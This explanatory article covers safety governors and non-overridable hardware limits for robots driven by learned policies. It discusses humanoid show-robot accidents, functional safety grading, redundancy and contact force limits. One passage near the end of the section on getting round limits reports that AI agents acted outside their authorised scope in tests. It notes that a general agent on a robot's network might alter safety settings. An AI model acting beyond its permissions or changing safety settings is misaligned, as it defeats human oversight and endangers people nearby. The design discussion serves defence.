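# Independent safety governors and non-overridable limits in robots controlled by learned policies

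## What is a safety governor, and why does a learned policy need one?

A safety governor is a separate control layer that can limit, correct or stop a robot's movements, and that the software choosing those movements cannot overrule. Engineers fit such layers to factory arms, wheeled robots and, more recently, humanoid robots. Protective stops are decades older than machine learning in robotics, and most of the vocabulary comes from that older practice. But a growing number of robots now run on a learned policy, a program trained from data that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions, and nobody can list in advance everything such a program will do.

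### Two mishaps in 2026

Two accidents with humanoids drew wide press coverage in 2026. One happened at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) describes a robot that danced too close to a table, swept dishes and chopsticks to the floor, and kept swinging its arms while three employees ducked and tried to hold it. The damage was limited to a few spilled sauces.

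An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode, and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) also reports that staff blamed human error. The company, Haidilao, denied any malfunction and described the moves as preprogrammed in a statement to NBC News, quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. According to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, it added that the robot had come closer to the table than usual at a customer's request, and that the tight space had affected its movement. These accounts can both be true, since someone could have started the wrong dance while the robot was too close to the table.

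It is less clear why stopping the robot took so long. Jacobs observed from the video, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, that one employee held the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its companion app. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern thought that the robot ought to have an emergency switch and that the staff did not seem to know how to use it. The press reports do not establish whether it had one.

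The other accident happened on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in Xinjiang. A humanoid robot was performing martial-arts moves in front of a close ring of families when it spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. His family later said he was unhurt. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, while *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, describes it only as "likely" a G1. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) cites Chinese media reports that the park's manager was operating the robot and that no cordon kept the crowd back.

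The cause remains unclear. Unitree had not commented when Mint reported the incident, and the park and the city offices gave reporters no explanation, according to the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026). The reports disagree about what happened just after the kick. Mint describes the robot stumbling, recovering and continuing its routine, while 星岛头条 reports that it stopped at once and backed away. A robot that carries on after hitting a child has no working reaction to contact, but one that stops may have such a reaction or an operator who intervened quickly.

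As far as has been reported, both robots were performing moves that a person had chosen in advance. It is unclear from press accounts whether a learned controller kept them balanced, but neither case is known to involve a learned policy choosing a bad action. Even so, they are evidence that a command harmless on an empty stage becomes dangerous when people stand close. On these two robots, nothing appears to have intervened between the command and the motors in time.

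Similar accidents have happened at other shows. In March 2026, a boy in a shopping mall in Linyi climbed over the cordon and a robot's leg struck him. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) reports the rental company's explanation that the robot could not break off a move in time once it had received the command. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed for the article, said that mature technical protections exist but that many shows do not reduce torque or range of movement, for the sake of the effect. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) lists further injuries, including one in November 2025 in which a five-year-old girl lost four teeth after an operator misjudged the distance.

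### From command to motor

A command passes through several stages before a robot moves. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The policy receives camera images and joint angles and outputs a target, such as "hand three centimetres forward, one centimetre up". It may do this anywhere from a few times to a few dozen times a second. The motion controller turns each target into a smooth path for every joint and updates that path hundreds or thousands of times a second. On a legged robot, it also has to keep the machine upright. Power-electronic units called motor drives then switch current through the motor windings to produce the required torque. The motors turn the joints, usually through gears, and sensors on the joints send the measured positions back to the earlier stages.

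A show robot has much the same chain, with a recorded dance or a person's remote control at the top instead of the policy.

The governor runs alongside this chain. It takes its own readings, such as joint speeds, contact forces or the distance to the nearest person, and compares them with limits that engineers set beforehand. Suppose the policy commands the hand to move toward a bystander at one metre per second, but the limit in that situation is 0.25 metres per second. The governor can limit the command, slowing the hand to the permitted speed without changing its direction. It can correct the command by substituting a nearby safe one, such as a path that bends around the person. Or it can stop the robot, either by braking the joints in a controlled way or by removing the drives' ability to produce torque.

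Where the governor acts determines which mistakes it can catch. A governor between the policy and the motion controller can use context, such as where the cup is and where the arm is heading, to correct commands with little disruption to the task. But it can't correct a fault further down, such as a bug in the motion controller that sends the arm the wrong way. A stop at the drives is cruder and may make the robot drop the cup, but if it has its own hardware and wiring, it works against every error above it, whether the error came from the policy, the motion controller or an employee who picked the wrong dance. Designers therefore often combine a fine correction high in the chain with a blunt stop at the bottom.

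### Why nobody can list what a learned policy will do

A conventional factory robot runs a fixed program, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper, moving to another point and waiting for a signal from the conveyor. An engineer can read the program, run it slowly, measure the space that the arm sweeps through and put a fence around it. If the program branches on ten yes-or-no signals, there are 1,024 combinations, and a tester can try them all. Parts may still break and the program may still contain errors, but the intended behaviour can be listed in full.

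A learned policy has no such list. Its developers typically collect many demonstrations, often by having people steer the robot by remote control, and record the camera images together with the person's actions. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the program's output resembles the recorded actions. Other policies learn by trial and error in simulation, guided by a score. Both methods produce a large table of weights, and reading them does not reveal what the arm will do when a child reaches for the cup.

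The most general learned policies at present are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, gave the class its name. Its developers took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot demonstrations. RT-2 outputs each action as a short string of whole numbers, in the same way it outputs words. These numbers encode how far to move and turn the hand and how far to close the gripper. VLAs are attractive because they may carry out instructions and handle objects that were not in any robot demonstration. This also creates the safety problem, because a VLA is most useful in situations its developers did not try.

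A learned policy has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of different images has more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that a tester can ignore, but the rest include every kitchen, every light and every way of standing in front of a robot. Testers can only try a sample and trust that the policy will behave in untried cases as it did in similar ones, but nobody has a reliable rule for what counts as similar. Small errors also accumulate. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the camera image differs slightly from those in the training data, the next action is a little worse, and the robot can end up somewhere that no demonstrator ever took it.

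A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and AI-driven humanoids "probabilistic". That is partly right, since many policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. But a policy that always gave the same output for the same image would be just as hard to vouch for, because no camera delivers exactly the same image twice, and nobody can compute in advance how the output changes across all the images a workplace will produce. Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts it better in Manufacturing Digital's *NVIDIA & Agility*. "There is always a chance that they will make a mistake," she said of AI models that control robots. She then asked how the robot will respond when that happens.

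### The vocabulary of functional safety

Long before learned policies existed, engineers developed functional safety, the discipline of making protective control functions work reliably even when parts fail. For example, when a hand breaks the beam of a light curtain in front of a press, the press must stop, even if one relay in the circuit has welded shut.

Some protection doesn't require functional safety. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. A gripper with a weak motor stays weak whatever the software commands, so that limit holds without any detection or switching. This is the better solution where the physics allows it. It doesn't work for machines that must be heavy and strong to do their work, and humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

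The unit of functional safety is the safety function, which is one specified protective action. One example is stopping an arm if its hand moves faster than 250 millimetres per second while a technician stands next to it and teaches it new positions. A usable specification gives the condition, the action and the deadline for completing the action. "Avoid hurting people" is not a safety function, because no engineer could test whether a circuit performs it.

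A safety function brings the robot to a safe state when the robot reaches a limit or the system finds a fault. For an arm on a factory floor, the safe state is usually standstill, with the brakes on and no torque in the motors. A safe state is harder to achieve for a two-legged robot, because without power "it can fall over and crush you", as Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the same reporter.

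Two scales grade how reliable a safety function has to be. ISO 13849, a machinery standard, uses Performance Levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both scales are based on the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
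|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

A failure is dangerous here if it removes the protection and nothing reveals the loss. An example is a laser scanner that keeps reporting an empty floor while someone walks across it. If the scanner instead goes dead and the robot halts, the failure is a nuisance but safe. A function with a calculated rate of one dangerous failure per two million hours, counting everything from scanner to brakes, falls within the range for PL d. This is the default grade in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. On the other scale, makers of motor drives commonly rate the function that removes motor torque at SIL 3, which means fewer than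 one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

Research on humanoids has been slow to adopt this apparatus. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*. Most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standardisation, and Sárosi found that adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### How long a clean record would have to be

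A manufacturer might hope to do without a safety governor and instead run the robots without an accident for long enough to call the policy safe. A short calculation shows how long that would take.

If dangerous events occur at random with a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). After n hours without an event, we can reject with 95% confidence any rate that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate we can't reject satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

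Therefore, n must be about 3 million hours to show a rate below one dangerous event per million hours. One robot would have to run continuously for some 340 years to reach that total. If one dangerous event occurs during those hours, n rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That figure does not mean the hours were free of dangerous events. Even if they were, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/65,000, or about 4.6 dangerous events per 100,000 hours, some 46 times the ceiling of PL d. A fleet with a true rate of one event per 100,000 hours, ten times that ceiling, would have a 52% chance of recording none in 65,000 hours.

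The hours also provide little evidence about what people most want to know, which is how safe the robot is when someone stands within reach. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers, as Claims Journal notes. Agility designed the new Digit 5 to work near people, but it starts with almost no record of doing so.

Larger fleets will shorten the wait. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, speaks of customers putting 150 robots into one warehouse, and 150 robots running day and night would reach 3 million hours in about two years and three months. But adding up hours this way assumes a constant rate, and that assumption fails whenever the developers retrain the policy or a customer moves the robots to a different kind of site. Both may well happen several times in two years. After retraining, hours from the old policy count as evidence about the new one only if someone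 can show that the two behave alike, which nobody knows how to do.

The comparison with PL d only illustrates scale, because PL d grades a safety function, not a policy. The policy's rate counts dangerous commands or accidents, while the safety function's rate counts hours in which the protection silently fails. This difference is why a governor is worth having. If a poor policy issues a dangerous command every hundred hours, but a working governor catches every one, nobody gets hurt until the governor fails. At PL d, that happens less than once in a million hours, so injuries can begin no more often than that. A worse policy would trigger more stops and get less work done, but the limit on how often injuries can begin would stay the same.

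Engineers can establish the governor's failure rate without running a robot for 340 years. They calculate it from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, how these parts back each other up, and how quickly the system detects a fault. Failure rates don't cover design mistakes. For those, reviewers depend on the governor being small enough to examine completely and test against every condition in its specification, which they could never do with a VLA.

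A governor protects only against dangers that someone has specified and that its sensors can detect. A speed limit, for example, does not stop a robot from gently setting a hot pan down on someone's hand. For the dangers it does cover, the governor provides the assurance of safety while the policy handles tasks in situations too varied to program by hand. The governor can be much simpler than the policy because it does not need to model cups or shelves.

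## What makes a limit impossible for the policy's software to override?

A limit is non-overridable if nothing the policy's computer sends can cancel it, whatever program that computer is running. Engineers achieve this by giving the stop signal its own physical route from the sensors to the motors and designing each link so that a broken part stops the robot. Training the policy to respect the limit isn't enough. Neither is a checking routine on the same computer, because a fault that corrupts the policy can corrupt the routine too.

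### One stop signal, from scanner to motor

Suppose a learned policy is swinging a robot arm towards a shelf when someone steps in front of it. A safety-rated laser scanner on the robot's base detects the person's legs.

The scanner has two output wires. Each carries 24 volts while the space is clear and drops to zero when someone enters, so a cut cable has the same effect as a person entering. A damaged wire could also touch a live one and stay at 24 volts even when someone enters. To detect this fault, the scanner regularly switches each output off for a thousandth of a second or less and checks that the voltage falls. The policy's computer may receive a copy of the scanner's measurements for navigation, but it has no connection that could put a voltage on the two output wires. For a limit on joint speed, the two channels are typically two position sensors on the same joint.

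Both wires end at the safety controller, which contains two processors. Each reads the inputs and separately determines whether the arm may keep moving, and the arm moves only while both results allow it. If the results differ for longer than a brief tolerance, the controller treats this as a fault and stops the arm. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) traces this duplication to the older edition of ISO 10218, under which no single fault may remove the safety function. ISO 13849 calls this structure Category 3. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, every safety function built into the company's arms is Category 3, PL d.

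The policy runs on separate hardware from the safety controller and cannot write to the controller's program. For example, an ordinary program can display the safety variables on one of ABB's safety controllers but cannot change them, according to ABB's *Programming AC500-S CPU*.

The decision to stop has to reach the motor drives. An arm has six or seven of them and a humanoid may have dozens, so running separate safety wires to each would add weight and connections that can break. Many robots therefore send the decision over the same network that carries the motion commands. One protocol for this is FailSafe over EtherCAT (FSoE). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists it among the safety features of the humanoid Digit. Dexterity uses it on Mech, a two-armed robot that handles heavy packages, according to Robotics 24/7's *How Beckhoff Automation’s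 EtherCAT and controllers power Dexterity’s Mech ‘superhumanoid’ robot*.

Engineers call the network in this arrangement a black channel because the safety argument does not depend on how well the network works. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) presents a layout in which an ordinary controller routes the safety messages and the devices at each end do all the checking. A message contains the safety data, a number that identifies the connection, and a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. The receiving drive repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. According to SA Instrumentation & Control, both ends also keep a count of messages and include it in the calculation without sending it. An old message that arrives again therefore fails the check.

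Lost messages require a different defence, a watchdog timer that triggers a safe reaction unless it is reset in time. The safety controller starts its timer whenever it sends a message, and a valid reply must arrive before the timer expires. The drive monitors the controller in the same way. If either timer expires, the device resets the connection and its outputs go to the safe state. They can leave that state only after the two devices repeat the whole start-up sequence. The EtherCAT Technology Group puts the remaining risk from transmission errors below one dangerous failure in a billion hours, even if the network corrupts one bit in every hundred. That limit is 1% of the failure rate SIL 3 allows for the complete safety function.

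The robot therefore stops if a crash, an overload or a bug in the computer that routes these messages loses, delays or garbles them. The chance that the computer accidentally produces a valid permission to move is negligible. Deliberate forgery is a separate risk, discussed again below.

In the drive, a safety circuit with two processors of its own decodes the message and triggers safe torque off. The motor needs a rotating magnetic field to keep turning, and the drive creates one by switching six transistors on and off in a precise order. The drive's software calculates the order and sends it to the transistors through light-emitting diodes, whose flashes cross an insulating gap. Control Techniques' *Safe Torque Off* describes a design in which the safety input powers those diodes. Without 24 volts at that input, the diodes stay dark and no switching pattern reaches the transistors, even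 if the software keeps calculating them.

This last link contains no software, only simple components whose failure rates engineers know well. Control Techniques quotes 8 dangerous failures in 10 billion hours. IMPO's *Motor Drive Safe Torque Off Improves Equipment Safety* states more generally that a drive's software cannot disable safe torque off. Some drives also duplicate this protection. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes a drive in which one input disconnects the upper transistors and a second disconnects the lower ones. Either is enough to prevent motion, and the drive reports a fault if the two inputs don't switch together. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* describes a drive in which an internal fault permanently locks the switching signals.

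Broken transistors can't keep the motor turning, because a random pattern of short circuits doesn't produce a rotating field. But Control Techniques warns that permanent-magnet motors, the type most robot joints use, can jerk once if two particular transistors short-circuit while the drive is disabled. The shaft can turn by up to 360 degrees divided by the number of magnetic poles. With eight poles and a 100:1 reduction gearbox, the joint would move less than half a degree.

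Safe torque off has limits that matter more in daily use. It can take up to 20 milliseconds to act, and a hand moving at one metre per second covers two centimetres in that time. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the motor then coasts to a halt without braking and that voltage remains inside the drive, so a technician who opens the cabinet needs a separate switch. A raised arm would fall, so robot arms usually have brakes that springs close when power is lost.

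### What independence requires

This chain protects people only if the safety controller and the policy's computer share nothing whose failure would disable both. The first requirement is separate processors, because a large neural network can occupy all the computing time on a shared one and delay a safety check that should run every few milliseconds. Separate memory prevents a buggy program from overwriting a speed limit. Separate power supplies, or at least separate surge protection, keep one electrical fault from destroying both computers. The computers also need separate clocks. If both take their timing from one clock and it slows to half speed, a 20-millisecond watchdog takes 40 milliseconds to run out, and no program that uses that clock can detect the error.

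Loss of a signal must also lead to the safe state. In the signals that a safety controller sends to a Universal Robots arm, zeros trigger the emergency stop, select manual mode and switch the arm to its reduced limits, and only a one clears the stop. A message that fails to all zeros therefore leaves the arm in its most protected state. If the policy's computer freezes just after ordering the arm forward, the motion controller could keep executing that order, so another watchdog stops the arm when new commands stop arriving.

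The limits belong in memory that the policy's computer cannot write to. The policy can still request a stricter limit, such as a lower speed when approaching a tray of glasses. The safety controller can apply the lower of the stored and requested limits, so a request to raise a limit has no effect.

Someone must be able to change the limits when the robot gets a heavier gripper or moves to another site. ABB's manual for its safety controllers, *Programming of AC500-S safety CPU*, instructs the project's administrator to set a password. Universal Robots' *UR3 User Manual* has sections on both a password lock and a safety checksum. The robot calculates the checksum from all the safety settings, so an inspector who knows the approved value can see whether anyone has changed a setting since the approval.

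### A separate box, a separate processor or part of a chip

An external safety controller has its own housing and power supply. An inspector can trace each wire into and out of it, and a change to the policy's software can't affect it. The controller also adds weight and cabling and takes up space, which matters more on a mobile robot than on an arm bolted to the floor.

If the external controller is not on the robot, its connection becomes a hazard because it can fail. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of Digit used this setup and fell when communication with the controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on board to step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision.

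An integrated safety controller sits on the robot's main control board and has two processors of its own. It is smaller and cheaper than a separate box, but its designers have to show that a short circuit or an overheated board can't disable the main computer and both safety processors in a way that leaves the motors running.

The most compact solution is an isolated region on a shared chip, with its own processor cores, memory and clock, and hardware barriers that prevent the rest of the chip from writing into it. Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022) describes a design with one safety channel inside the main computing processor and the other inside the communication processor, which saves board space and component costs. Because the channels are on different chips, if one chip fails, the other channel still works. With both channels on a single chip, the designers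 would need another circuit outside it to cut the torque if the whole chip failed.

Developers of humanoids are pursuing both separate and integrated safety systems. Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025) describes safety monitoring on a controller separate from the robot's main operating system. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German project, instead plans a single onboard computer that runs vision-language-action models, detects people and handles safety, with SIL 3 as the target. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics also combines AI computing and safety on one platform.

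For a robot with a learned policy, the separate box still has an advantage after the first approval. Developers retrain policies often, and a new version may use the chip's memory and processor cores differently. On a shared chip, someone therefore has to show with each release that the barriers still hold under the new load. If the barriers are in hardware, full-load tests by the chip's maker can provide that evidence.

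### What self-testing achieves

Separation doesn't prevent a safety channel from failing unnoticed. Regular testing guards against this, and a simple calculation shows how much the test interval matters.

Suppose a channel fails dangerously once per million hours on average (λ), and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours (τ). If the channel passed its last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), or approximately λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after a test to one in a thousand just before the next. Its average is half the final value, λτ/2, as Vatn (2022) derives in *TPK4120*. The channel is therefore unavailable 0.05% of the time.

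Suppose also that the policy issues one hazardous command every 10 hours, or 10,000 in 100,000 hours. Of these, 0.05%, or 5, arrive while the channel isn't working.

The failures behind this average would come in clusters. A hidden fault lasts 500 hours on average, long enough for 50 hazardous commands. About nine robots in ten would operate for 100,000 hours without a fault, while the tenth would let through a long run of hazardous commands. In practice the run would often end early, because the first unchecked command may cause an accident that reveals the fault. Vatn explains that the standards grade frequently used safety functions by failures per hour, not by time out of action, because a hazardous command will probably arrive before anyone repairs the fault.

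If the channel tests itself every hour and stops the robot when it finds a fault, the average share of time it is out of action falls to 0.00005%. The number of hazardous commands that get through falls to 0.005 per 100,000 hours, a thousandth of the earlier figure. The number of faults that let any through falls only by a factor of about 20, because after about one fault in 20 a hazardous command arrives before the next test.

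The thousandfold gain also assumes that the self-test finds every fault. If it finds 90% of them and the rest remain until the technician's visit, about 0.5 commands get through per 100,000 hours, which is only a tenfold improvement.

### When one cause disables both channels

Adding a second channel can help as much as hourly testing, but only if a failure in one channel makes a failure in the other no more likely. In that case, if a technician tests both channels every 1,000 hours, both are dead at once for a fraction (λτ)²/3 of the time, or about one part in three million.

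Real channels often fail together. A voltage surge can burn out both processors, and heat or moisture can affect two sensors in the same joint. Two copies of one program contain the same bug. A technician who misunderstands the instructions will misadjust both scanners. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and in the usual model they make up a share β of each channel's dangerous failures. The fraction of time without protection is then roughly βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. For the channels in the example, this gives the following results.

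| Arrangement | Time without protection | Hazardous commands that get through per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested every 1,000 hours | 0.05% | 5 |
| One channel, tested every hour | 0.00005% | 0.005 |
| Two channels, tested every 1,000 hours, no common causes | 0.00003% | 0.003 |
| The same, with 2% common-cause failures | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| The same, with 15% common-cause failures | 0.0075% | 0.75 |

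If the two channels fail independently, the second improves protection by a factor of 1,500. If 2% of failures have a common cause that affects both channels, that factor falls to about 50, and at 15% it falls to less than 7.

Testing more often shortens each outage, but it doesn't make simultaneous failures rarer. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* points out that a two-channel system's dangerous failure rate is at least β times the undetected failure rate of one channel, however often it is tested. The full formula in IEC 61508, reproduced in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), adds terms for repair times and for faults that the self-tests detect, but it contains the same common-cause term.

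So it matters a good deal whether β is nearer 2% or 15%. Under ISO 13849, designers may assume that β is no more than 2% if their system scores at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist. Protection against environmental influences earns 25 points, as Reer's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures* explains. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* lists 20 for using different technologies in the two channels, 15 for physically separating their wiring and 15 for protection against excess voltage and similar stresses.

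Field data from another industry are less favourable. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They looked for safety components of the same type that had failed from the same cause, and used the results to recommend β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 hidden dangerous failures involved common causes. The share varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

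Valves and gas detectors on an oil platform face salt and corrosion that a warehouse robot doesn't, so these values don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a checklist can give a designer too much confidence. In the example, a β of 2% gives 2 simultaneous failures per 100 million hours, which is within the range of PL e. A β of 15% gives 15 per 100 million hours, which is only PL d. Nobody appears to have published comparable field data for robots.

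The best protection is for the channels to have little in common. One channel might measure speed with a sensor on the motor, and the other with a sensor of a different make behind the gears. Different teams might write the two programs. But both teams usually work from the same specification, so an error in it affects both channels.

### How people and software can still get round a limit

Some safety functions have to pause during normal operation. A light curtain guarding the entrance to a robot's workspace, for instance, must let loaded pallets through without stopping the robot. This planned, temporary suspension under defined conditions is called muting, and the EtherCAT Technology Group rightly lists it as a safety function itself. The safety controller should start muting based on its own sensors, for example when two of them detect a pallet in the right order, and should always end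 it after a fixed time. If the policy's computer could start muting by itself, it could override the limit.

Maintenance modes raise a similar problem, because a technician sometimes has to stand next to a moving arm to find out why it drops parts. Opening the gate would normally stop the arm. In a well-designed maintenance mode, the arm can move with the gate open, but at no more than 250 millimetres per second and only while the technician holds down a switch. Only someone with a key or password can select the mode, and the robot cannot return to full speed until the technician has left and closed the gate.

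Where machines lack such modes, people disable the protection. The German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them occupational safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, they estimated that workers defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. The permanent cases are more dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know the safeguard has been defeated. About a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at their own workplace or one they supervised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes some 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to the practice.

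These figures are estimates from volunteers whom DGUV recruited at trade fairs and seminars and through social media, and they cover machinery in general. An earlier German study put the share at 37%, but DGUV applies that figure to stationary machines, while KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) applies it to protective devices. The two surveys are therefore weak evidence that the problem has shrunk, although 57% of the later respondents believed it had.

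The reasons people gave are more useful for design. In the later survey, 63% named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards, and about half named setting up or repairing the machine. Workers defeated movable guards, such as gates with interlocks, far more often than devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Half of the respondents knew of a case that a superior also knew about. Safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Robot makers can counter this with safe modes for awkward jobs, sensors that are hard to cover or bridge, and a controller that detects a signal that never changes. KAN likewise argues for removing the incentive to defeat safeguards.

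A learned policy can give staff a reason to disable the governor, even when the policy's software cannot override the limit. If the policy issues a hazardous command every hour and the governor stops the robot each time, the staff will be tempted to switch the governor off.

The limit can also be wrong from the start. If someone misplaces a decimal point, a governor will enforce a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second as reliably as the intended 0.25. Universal Robots warns that safety settings that differ from those needed for risk reduction can leave serious hazards in place. A checksum won't catch the error, because it only shows that the loaded settings match the approved ones. A second person has to check the numbers against the risk assessment, and someone has to measure how fast the finished robot moves and where it stops.

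A software update can undo a limit by changing the safety program or its settings. ABB's programming tool therefore will not compile a safety project when the checksum of a safety library has changed, until someone deletes the old library by hand and adds the new one. In its *Checklist for configuration and wiring*, ABB also asks customers to restrict access to the cabinet that houses the safety controller, to avoid unintended changes to its firmware. On robots that receive new policies over the internet, the policy's update service should not have permission to write to the safety controller. Changes to the safety program are then made separately, with their own approval and tests.

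Network intrusion is a harder problem, because functional safety calculations deal with accidental faults and cannot assign a failure rate to an intelligent adversary. The FSoE checksum makes it very unlikely that noise will pass as a valid message, but it is not a cryptographic signature, so it doesn't prove who sent the message. The usual countermeasures are to separate the robot's internal network from the office network and the internet, accept only cryptographically signed updates, and block remote changes to safety settings. A direct wire from an emergency stop button to the drives' safe torque off inputs adds a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the network.

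The same measures protect against software that is already inside the robot. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. A policy that only outputs joint targets cannot change a safety setting, but a more general agent that can run programs and send messages over the robot's network might be able to. If a setting can change only while a person turns a key on the robot itself, nobody has to predict whether the agent would try to change it.

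## How are limits on contact force set and enforced?

To stop a robot at the right moment, a safety controller needs a limit to compare its readings with. For a robot that works within reach of people, one such limit is how hard it may touch them. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits. It suits work such as shared assembly, where a person and a robot arm reach for the same parts all day and a robot that stopped whenever the person came near would get little done.

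The limits differ for clamping ("quasi-static contact" in the standards) and brief impacts ("transient contact"). In a clamp, the robot traps part of a person's body against a table, a wall or another part of the robot, and the force lasts until the robot backs off. In a brief impact, the body part is free to move away.

### Limits based on pain

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the contact limits now in use largely to an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, combines these results with earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers.

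The Mainz measurements used slow pressure, so they apply directly only to clamping. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 doubles most of the limits, because tissue tolerates a short load better. The chest limit is 140 newtons (N) for clamping, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 280 N for a brief impact. The specification does not double the limits for the skull, forehead and face.

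A limit at the onset of pain should leave some margin before injury, but nobody knows how much. Data on mild injuries are scarce, as Zanella and colleagues point out, because most injury research relies on dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. ISO/TS 15066 describes its limits as based on few experiments and open to revision. Newer studies have measured pain in actual impacts and distinguished its onset from the most pain people will tolerate, but the limits haven't changed yet.

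The 2016 values are still current. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the specification with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 and found that the limits had moved into an annex of the standard unchanged. The new edition also requires integrators, the companies that build robots into workplaces, to measure contact forces and pressures. It requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

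### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

The robot can't measure an impact force until it has hit someone. Engineers therefore calculate the highest speed at which an impact would stay within the force limit, and the governor keeps the robot at or below that speed at all times.

The usual calculation treats the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the compressed tissue. When they collide, the spring compresses, slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force peaks when both masses move at the same speed, because the spring expands from then on.

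If the robot arrives at relative speed v, the energy in the spring at that moment is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses:

1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

A spring of stiffness k that exerts a force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For a brief impact on the chest, the force limit is 280 N, the chest's stiffness is 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and the body's effective mass is 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass is 10.9 kg and the permitted speed is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s. An impact at that speed compresses the chest by 11 mm, and the tissue absorbs about 1.6 J, the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from 16 cm.

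Heavier humanoids have to move more slowly. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For an 89 kg humanoid carrying 20 kg, that would be 64.5 kg, which lowers the permitted speed to about 0.36 metres per second. This estimate is rough because the rule was meant for arms on a fixed base. When a humanoid swings one hand while standing still, far less than half its mass contributes to the impact, but when it walks into somebody, more than half may contribute.

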